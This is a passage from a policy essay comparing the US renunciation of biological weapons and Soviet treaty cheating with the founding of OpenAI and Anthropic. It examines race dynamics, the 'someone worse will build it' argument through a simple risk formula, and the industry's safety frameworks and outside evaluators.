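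In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, summarized the review in a top-secret paper. They described biological agents as highly toxic and cheap, but hard to control and unpredictable. The agents also work slowly, so retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve anything. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

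Nixon's advisers admitted that they knew little about other countries' programs, and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". Most arguments for racing depend on a prediction about the rival, but the case against biological weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union was doing. If it had no biological weapons, the United States had nothing to match, and if it did have them, American germs would neither stop an attack nor punish it in time.

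Time's *Banning the Germs* reports that the Pentagon had insisted the United States needed chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union. That is a version of the lead argument. But by the autumn of 1969, Laird's own office wanted to keep only defensive research on biological weapons, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

Nixon (1969) presented the decision as one of several disarmament initiatives in his November 25 *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renamed what remained of the program "The Biological Research Program". The United States would destroy its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and do research only for defense. The order still allowed work on offensive uses where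 defensive research required it, an exception that suspicious foreigners could later cite.

Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept the United States' chemical weapons, about 30,000 tons of them, and promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. Almost all his advisers thought biological weapons were useless, but they disagreed about whether chemical weapons were useful. There was a plausible military reason to keep chemical weapons. If an enemy used nerve gas, a reply in kind would force its soldiers to fight in the same cumbersome protective clothing as the Americans.

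He may also have wanted to discourage poorer countries from building a "poor man's atomic bomb". Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a book review, points out that secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. On this view, the United States misleadingly claimed that they had little military use in order to protect the advantage its nuclear weapons gave it. The staff summary doesn't mention this motive, so the evidence for it is circumstantial. The claim was also partly true, because even a weapon that can kill millions adds little to a large nuclear arsenal, though it could greatly strengthen a country without one.

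### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already abandoned its biological weapons and was proposing a treaty to ban them, although earlier negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Limiting American work to defense was the only option in the review that let the United States support the British draft. The Soviet Union opposed the draft but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers negotiated the final text.

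The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. It has no inspection system. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the superpowers removed provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, although other historians disagree about whether the draft provided for on-site inspection. The United States had less reason than usual to insist on inspections, since it had decided that it didn't need biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

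### The secret program and how it came out

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons program in 1928, when, Leitenberg says, no other country had one. At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program. So the Soviet Union signed in bad faith, rather than signing sincerely and deciding to cheat later. The expanded program used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

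Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, did part of the work. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them.

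In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological weapons plant. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons program of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. Western governments suspected the plant but could not send inspectors.

They learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers that record how Soviet officials reacted. In December they agreed to keep blaming natural causes for Sverdlovsk. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons,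 and the ministry backed down. In May the American and British ambassadors protested jointly in Moscow. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials raised the program as many as fifteen times between then and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the program had continued until March of that year. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military sites, but talks about the visits failed in 1996. Two decades later, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials had gone back to denying that an offensive program had ever existed.

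### Did American restraint invite the cheating?

Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would not follow the American example was right. It is much less clear that the example encouraged the Soviet Union to build more. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of the Soviet decision, but the account is partly a reconstruction. The Soviet documents remain secret, and the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history had not been senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

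In his account, the campaign for a bigger program came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate.

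Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. Some officials in the Defense Ministry thought the program was achieving nothing and that the country's growing nuclear strength made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case, since the Americans had reached a similar conclusion. Smirnov probably countered that the United States had lied and moved its program into private companies and universities.

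If that is right, a continuing American program would have helped Smirnov. The Soviet military habitually copied American weapons, and Leitenberg observes that almost every line of research in the expanded Soviet program followed something already visible in the American program before 1969. A better argument that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint is that an enemy that has stopped making biological weapons may be easier to surprise with them. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued secret weapons, which their enemies could not defend against. But he also gives reasons for the expansion unrelated to Nixon, such as fear of China, which fought the Soviet Union over their border in 1969.

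### A renunciation that looked like a trick

Many Soviet officials saw Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick, just as Sakharov had thought Stalin would see American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. American and foreign journalists watched the United States dispose of its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret Soviet program that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

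Americans had given the Soviets some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, without telling the rest of the government, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the offensive program had secretly continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the 2012 history argued that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the stories did not influence the decision to violate the convention. Both can be true, since the lies could have expanded the work on anthrax in a program that would have existed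 anyway.

Senate investigators revealed in 1975 that the CIA had also disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks this discovery was probably one motive for the Soviet program. It came too late to explain the expansion of 1971, but it would have made later American denials harder to believe.

A Soviet officer who distrusted the renunciation in 1971 was therefore mistaken but not unreasonable. The belief became self-sealing when its holders granted that the government laboratories had closed but said that the work had moved to universities and companies. After that, an empty laboratory was no evidence against the belief, and the United States could have disproved it only by opening every biology department and drug company in the country. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program between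 1971 and 1992. Officials could always conclude that the Americans had hidden it well. Zilinskas reports that the same story was still in use under Vladimir Putin.

He also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over. For them, the story that it continued was probably just a useful way to get money and keep the scientists working. That makes it harder to say what the United States could have done differently, because better evidence might persuade an officer who sincerely believes in a secret program, but not an official who benefits from pretending to.

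### What the cheating cost

The United States lost very little by giving up its biological weapons. Leitenberg found that Soviet bombers carrying germs could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and found no evidence of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles. He concluded that the Soviet weapons threatened Europe and China.

Ken Alibek, who was second in command at Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, gives a more frightening account. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he describes a 1988 meeting at which a general told him of a decision to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. Alibek calculated that one missile's ten warheads would need at least 400 kilograms of anthrax, and told the planners that producing enough for the missiles would take ten to fourteen days. The plan may never have gone beyond calculations, which would fit Leitenberg's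 findings. But Alibek also says that by the 1970s the Soviet Union had adapted smaller intercontinental missiles to carry germs, which conflicts with Leitenberg's account.

Even if Alibek is right, American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet plague. Vaccines, drugs and early warning might have, and both Nixon's order and the convention allowed work on them. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. In peacetime, secrecy kept the Soviet Union from threatening anyone with its biological weapons, because it denied having them.

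The cheating was still dangerous. Zilinskas thinks every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack, and Soviet planners may have meant to use plague or smallpox against the survivors of a nuclear war. No such war happened, so Americans escaped harm partly by luck. The people most likely to have been harmed by the program lived in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet collapse also created a risk that weapons or knowledge would spread. Alibek wrote that knowledge had reached hostile governments and terrorists, but Leitenberg later found that virtually none had spread.

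### Did other countries follow?

The American example helped to produce a treaty, which more than 100 countries signed in 1972. Most of them gave up nothing by signing, so the signatures are weak evidence that the example persuaded anyone. Before the renunciation, Nixon's advisers had reported that they knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security. Britain had disarmed without waiting for the United States. The Soviet Union signed and cheated, and South Africa and Iraq signed and then ran biological weapons programs in the 1980s. There is no good evidence that American restraint changed the mind of any government that really wanted these weapons. It may have discouraged some that were only mildly interested, but that is hard to confirm because governments leave few records of why they never started a program.

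The convention did help when the cheating came out. The United States and Britain could demand that Gorbachev and Yeltsin end the program because it violated a treaty their country had signed. The two governments could not have made that complaint if all three countries had openly kept biological weapons. American and European aid later helped convert many of the Soviet facilities to civilian work, although the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

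### When a country can afford to stop alone

The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because biological weapons were of little value to it, its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and the Soviet Union could not use a lead in germ warfare to control other nuclear powers. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back is the better choice even when the rival races, if the winner's advantage is close to zero.

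People who want the United States to race to superintelligence believe none of this applies to AI, because they expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. If they are right, the biological weapons case does not support a unilateral slowdown.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree among themselves. Those who fear loss of control can argue that an AI system nobody controls is worth little to its owner. Nixon's advisers saw the same drawback in germ weapons. But this argument applies only to systems too dangerous to control, and less capable systems are plainly useful. On the other two conditions, nuclear deterrence might survive superintelligence, and Scott Alexander thought that being first would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself explosively. But many people now want a slowdown because they think such self-improvement is close,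 so they can't also assume that a lead would be harmless. That gives them a good reason to ask for mutual restraint.

How soon a country must discover cheating also depends on how much the cheater gains by being first. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention came into force, and the United States could wait that long because the Soviet lead in germ warfare never threatened to become decisive. A government that expects a secret AI project to become decisive within a year would need to detect it within months.

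## The founding of OpenAI: building it before someone worse does

### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that anyone could "almost definitely not" stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk answered two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, which became public when the two men fought in court.

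Altman's email leaves out one part of the replacement argument, a reason to think that Google would be worse. But Musk had two, because he feared that Google would be careless about extinction and that it would end up with too much power. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports his testimony that he once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. That is one side's memory of a private conversation, told during a lawsuit. In February 2016 Musk also wrote that DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

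The email also moves from a claim that nobody can stop AI to a plan for building it, without addressing whether anyone could slow it down. Altman did want regulation and was working on a public letter about it. But in a June 2015 email, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed releasing the letter only after the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. That may have been good tactics, but it meant the founders committed to building AI before finding out how much a campaign for regulation could achieve.

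OpenAI (2015) put the argument more gently when it announced its existence on December 11, and it did not mention Google. It said that human-level AI might arrive at any time, and that the world would then need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. "Leading" matters here because a careful laboratory that is behind its competitors can't build the technology first. OpenAI would be a nonprofit, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

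The rival projects were real, unlike the German bomb. On launch day, Fortune (2015) named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies where much of the research was taking place. It was much less clear how close any of them was to human-level AI. Musk guessed in February 2016 that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". The American Air Force followed much the same rule during the missile gap. Musk's response was to ask for "a high sense of urgency", but the rule is safe only if the response to an overestimated rival does no harm.

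### From one alternative to three

The founders soon began to fear each other for the same reasons they feared Google. In 2017 they discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. That September Ilya Sutskever, the research director, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

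In January 2018 Musk declared that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He left the next month. According to OpenAI's account, which Entrepreneur quotes, he put its probability of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. Fortune (2024) quotes his view that even Tesla had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google, though not zero.

In 2021 several OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. By that November, Fortune (2023) noted, he was offering a rival to ChatGPT called Grok, despite having long warned about AI. The argument for one careful alternative to Google had therefore helped to produce three, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI had both come from OpenAI. The founders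 surely had other motives too. Rotblat found that curiosity kept many physicists at Los Alamos, and AI work pays far better than theirs did.

The cost of competing changed OpenAI. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because the "moral high ground" was its biggest tool. By late March, Altman was designing an investment that would pay large companies up to 50 times their money. Musk later sued over the change, and a jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

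Whatever the legal position, OpenAI's founders had expected it to be safer partly because it would be free from the need to make money, and it gave up some of that freedom to keep up. That doesn't make it as careless as the founders thought Google was. It did pause some of its work in August 2026, though nobody knows what Google would have done in its place.

### Did each entrant speed up the others?

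Some of the best evidence that OpenAI helped Google comes from OpenAI's own staff, who had no reason to exaggerate that help. An early mission page from OpenAI offered free software tools "for accelerating AI research". In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that kept publishing but could not seriously compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and apply it on a much larger scale.

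In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers had already warned Musk that OpenAI's openness might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. The founders therefore knew that their work might help others build dangerous systems, and planned to deal with that later. This evidence does not show how many months Google gained.

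OpenAI also started a bidding war. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. When Brockman asked for guidance on pay two months later, Musk told him to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". At first a bidding war only moves the same researchers from one laboratory to another, so this is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Over several years, though, high salaries draw more people into the field.

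The clearest reaction by a rival came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had a similar model but had not offered it as a general product, and it opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months. But releasing a product earlier does not necessarily bring more powerful systems forward by the same amount, because the company's researchers would have kept working in the meantime. The excitement over ChatGPT also drew attention from governments, which might have slowed development, but it attracted a great deal of investment too, and laboratories spend much of their money on the computing power that research needs.

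Any one entrant may not matter much, mainly because progress may depend more on hardware than on who is in the race. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. Google was also far ahead, with 83 papers submitted to a leading conference in 2018, against 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. On this view, Google would have reached the same point at about the same time without OpenAI. Yet Sutskever concluded from his forecast that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then increase its spending exponentially. If each laboratory buys hardware to keep up with the others, buying hardware is one way an entrant speeds up the field.

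New entrants can also make existing developers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, participants chose between developing AI safely and developing it faster but unsafely, at some risk to themselves. Once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do the same. Participants' appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices after controlling for the course of the game and their position in the race. Unsafe choices were less common when the personal risk was very high, but did not disappear. The experiment suggests that cautious people can push each other into recklessness, though we can't infer from a laboratory game how Google's managers behave.

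The 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman offers one explanation. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* sets it out, *n* teams each have an equal chance of winning on average, *S* is the expected chance of avoiding disaster, and *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. Each team's expected payoff is

*S*/*n* + (1 − *e*) × *S* × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With no enmity, this is *S*, so a team gains nothing by sacrificing safety to win. With full enmity, only its own victory counts. Someone who founds a laboratory because they would find a Google victory intolerable has a lot of enmity in this sense, and will be more tempted to cut corners if the laboratory falls behind.

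### George the chemist

Philosophers debated the replacement argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist who is in poor health, out of work and has small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

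Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, implies that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts this because he thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George takes the job, he will be the one making the weapons.

Jonathan Glover judges such choices by their consequences in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*; Glover, 2003). He calls the rule that one must not take part in wrongdoing oneself the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks people who follow this rule can care too much about their own virtue while others suffer for it. He thinks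 George should take the job if doing so really would lead to fewer deaths.

But Glover denies that "someone else will do it" is enough to show this. A scientist who refuses can do more useful work elsewhere. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. These side effects may be negligible for an unknown chemist but would be much larger for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Williams also thought George was too obscure for his example to influence anyone, but Altman and Musk were prominent enough that theirs could well have.

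Glover also explains why a small contribution to a harm still counts. He imagines 100 bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each with a plate of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one plate, each has robbed someone. Suppose each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers still lose their lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes Glover's principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if ten AI companies together bring a dangerous technology forward by two years, none can excuse itself by saying that its own share can't be measured.

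The argument for joining is also much stronger in George's case than it was in OpenAI's. Only one job is open, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. Altman and Musk didn't displace anyone at Google by founding OpenAI. They added a second laboratory, and could improve the outcome only by winning or by influencing the winner.

### When joining lowers the risk

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if another developer builds the technology first, and *r* the risk if we do. Let *w* be our chance of being first if we join, and *q* the chance that someone builds it if we stay out. Finally, let *d* be the risk that our entry adds by speeding everyone up. If we stay out, the total risk is *qR*. If we join, and someone then certainly builds it, the risk is *wr* + (1 − *w*)*R* + *d*. Joining therefore lowers the total risk only if

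*w*(*R* − *r*) > (1 − *q*)*R* + *d*.

The left side is what we gain by possibly replacing a more dangerous builder. The right side is the risk we create in cases where nobody else would have built it, plus the risk from extra speed. For George, *w* and *q* are both 1 and *d* is about zero, so he only has to be less dangerous than the other chemist.

Suppose *R* is 20% and *r* is 10%, so we are twice as safe as our rival, and we have a 30% chance of being first. The left side is then 3 percentage points. If *q* is 95%, the first term on the right is 1 point, and joining helps as long as *d* is below 2 points. If *q* is 80%, that term is 4 points, so joining does harm even if it doesn't speed anyone up. The table also shows the results for a 10% chance of being first.

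| Chance that someone builds it without us (*q*) | Added risk (*d*) must be below, if *w* = 30% | Added risk (*d*) must be below, if *w* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 95% | 2 points | 0 |
| 90% | 1 point | joining always harms |
| 85% | 0 | joining always harms |
| 80% | joining always harms | joining always harms |

So "they will probably build it anyway" is not enough, because even a developer twice as safe as the competition needs to be more than 85% sure of it in one column and more than 95% sure in the other. Musk's own estimates further weaken the case for joining. If OpenAI's chance of success was zero, the left side was also zero, and OpenAI's work could only add to the danger. If Tesla's chance was 2%, replacing Google would have gained 0.2 points, which even a slight acceleration would cancel.

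He was far too pessimistic about OpenAI, which became one of the leading developers. But a high *w* usually comes with a high *d*. To have a real chance of being first, a new laboratory has to hire the best researchers, buy enormous amounts of computing power and produce results that impress investors, and rivals respond to all of these. A founder who claims both a good chance of winning and almost no effect on the speed of the race has to explain how both can be true.

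The formula leaves out the benefits of AI. Suppose a safe outcome would be at least a quarter as good as a catastrophe would be bad. Then building AI is worthwhile at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a low *q* becomes a reason to join, because without us the world might not get those benefits. But someone who believes this doesn't need the replacement argument, because they want AI built whether or not anyone else would build it.

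The formula also doesn't separate accidents from misuse by the winner. A developer could be better than Google at keeping AI under control but worse at sharing power. Sutskever and Brockman had this worry about Musk. If *R* and *r* include misuse, a good record on technical safety isn't enough to show that *r* is lower.

Comparing joining with staying out also favors joining too much if it assumes that people who stay out do nothing. OpenAI's backers committed a billion dollars, and its founders included some of the best researchers in the field. They could have put the money and talent into safety research, or into Altman's letter about regulation. If that would have cut the total risk by a point, joining has to cut it by more to be the better choice.

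Even so, the inequality can hold. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of being first, and its system would carry a 5% risk while its rivals' would carry 20%. If *q* is 98%, joining lowers the total risk as long as *d* is below 4.1 points. A company might meet these conditions if it had much better safety methods, joined a crowded field, and kept quiet about advances that others could copy. If rivals also adopted its safety methods and this cut their risk by 2 points, the total risk would fall by another 1.4 points. Anthropic later relied heavily on this kind of influence. Someone who could show all this would have a good reason to join, and Glover would probably say they should.

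### When the argument seals itself

The argument's weak point is that it is hard to show who would build AI more safely. Founders judge their own safety, and usually rate it highly. In the same email in which he said that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. The people who later left to found Anthropic and xAI clearly disagreed. These founders can't all be the safest, but each can honestly believe they are and use the argument to justify joining the race.

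Suppose three new laboratories enter one after another. Each thinks its own risk is 10% and everyone else's is 20%, expects a 30% chance of being first, and adds 1 percentage point of risk by speeding up the race. If *q* is 95% for the first to enter and 100% for the other two, the first expects its entry to lower the total risk by 1 point, and the others each expect theirs to lower it by 2 points. But if all three are no safer than their rivals, the total risk rises from 19% to 23%.

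In his model of an AI race, Tan describes a related "Saviour's Trap", in which players with different beliefs about safety gain an extra reason to move first. He suggests that the trap can appear even without mistaken beliefs, if some players really invest more in safety than others. A developer may therefore be right that it is safer and still make the race worse.

Each new laboratory also makes the prediction "someone will build it anyway" more likely to come true. Suppose each existing developer has a 60% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. With one developer, *q* is 60%, with two it is 84%, and with three it is about 94%. With the earlier figures for *R*, *r* and *w*, a newcomer should stay out when there are one or two rivals, but may be right to join when there are three. So if the second and third developers join by mistake, the fourth can have a sound argument for joining.

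Politicians can also raise *q* by taking the outcome for granted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that Altman offered senators a choice between releasing AI gradually so that institutions could adjust and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He did not mention not building it as an option. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearings that he didn't think a pause would happen. A senator who believes this has little reason to propose a pause, which gives companies less reason to expect that anything will stop their rivals.

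Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that inevitability is "a choice, not a physical law". Like Grace, he points to technologies that people have held back, though such cases don't show that *q* is well below 1 for AI. Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe, doubts that AI companies are trapped in a race. He argues that each company already has good reason to choose a sensible speed, because extinction would kill its owners and staff along with everyone else, and the whole world would share the benefits of success. He thinks companies hurry because they estimate the risks and benefits differently.

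If he is right, a founder who thinks Google underestimates the danger should try to change Google's mind, which competing with it is unlikely to do. But OpenAI's founders did not expect everyone to share the benefits equally. They spent much of 2017 arguing about who would control the company, because they thought whoever controlled AGI might control much else.

A founder can keep the argument open to evidence by saying in advance what would count against it. OpenAI partly did this in April 2018, when it promised in its charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful about safety, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and its founders started it because they did not trust the rival that was ahead.

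## Anthropic: staying at the frontier to keep influence

OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI before Google did. The people who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic instead justified building it on the grounds that a company among the leaders can make all the others safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he hoped Anthropic would bring the total risk from AI below what it would have been without the company, and denies that the plan was to build safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI. This influence argument is easier to check than the replacement argument, because outsiders can see whether competitors and governments follow a company's example, though it is harder to tell why they do.

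### Why the company wants to be near the front

Researchers can study the dangers of the strongest models only if they have those models. A careful developer that paused while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also hoped to use what it learned about its own models to persuade governments to act.

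The third reason is that competitors copy a company that is winning staff and customers. Amodei calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

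Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks it doesn't. In his view, even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, so the company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence while improving safety too little.

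If the influence argument is right, there should be examples of rivals adopting safeguards that they would otherwise have adopted later or never, of laws that are stronger because Anthropic supported them, and of officials changing course on its advice.

### What competitors copied

Anthropic's best evidence is its safety policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into levels of danger and promised stronger safeguards at each level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) points out in a review of the policy's results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of these measures compulsory.

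But Anthropic credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models. Governments were also asking companies for safety policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the next year, several companies promised to write them. So the idea and some of the pressure to adopt it came from outside the frontier companies. Anthropic probably led other companies to adopt frameworks sooner by showing that a leading company could operate under one, but nobody knows how much sooner.

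In September 2026, as part of his plan to pace AI development, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

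Anthropic's example was at most one of several causes of this, although the gap of only a month makes it look like a race to the top. The White House had also recommended similar steps in late September, in an accord with the leading companies, and OpenAI had its own safety incidents to answer for.

The evaluators have already shown that they will criticize the company. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. This doesn't mean that the risk was high, but the review does show that Anthropic gave non-public material to people who might embarrass it. METR expected the company to revise its report.

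### Laws and the Pentagon

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

In 2024 Anthropic had helped to weaken a stronger bill, California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any disaster happened. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow that power and drop a planned new agency, and they made many of the changes it wanted. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Amodei says the company was cautious about regulation in those years because a law written before the dangers were clear might have imposed useless rules and missed the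 real risks. He now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

Amodei's critics doubted that the company's lobbying matched this. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. It would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. In this episode people outside the race seem to have influenced Anthropic without having a frontier model.

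Williams and Freund make the related criticism that if Anthropic believes only rules for everyone can solve the problem, it should have pushed harder for them. The company conceded in February 2026 that safety had gained little traction in Washington, where officials cared more about competitiveness. The September accord was some progress, but its commitments are voluntary.

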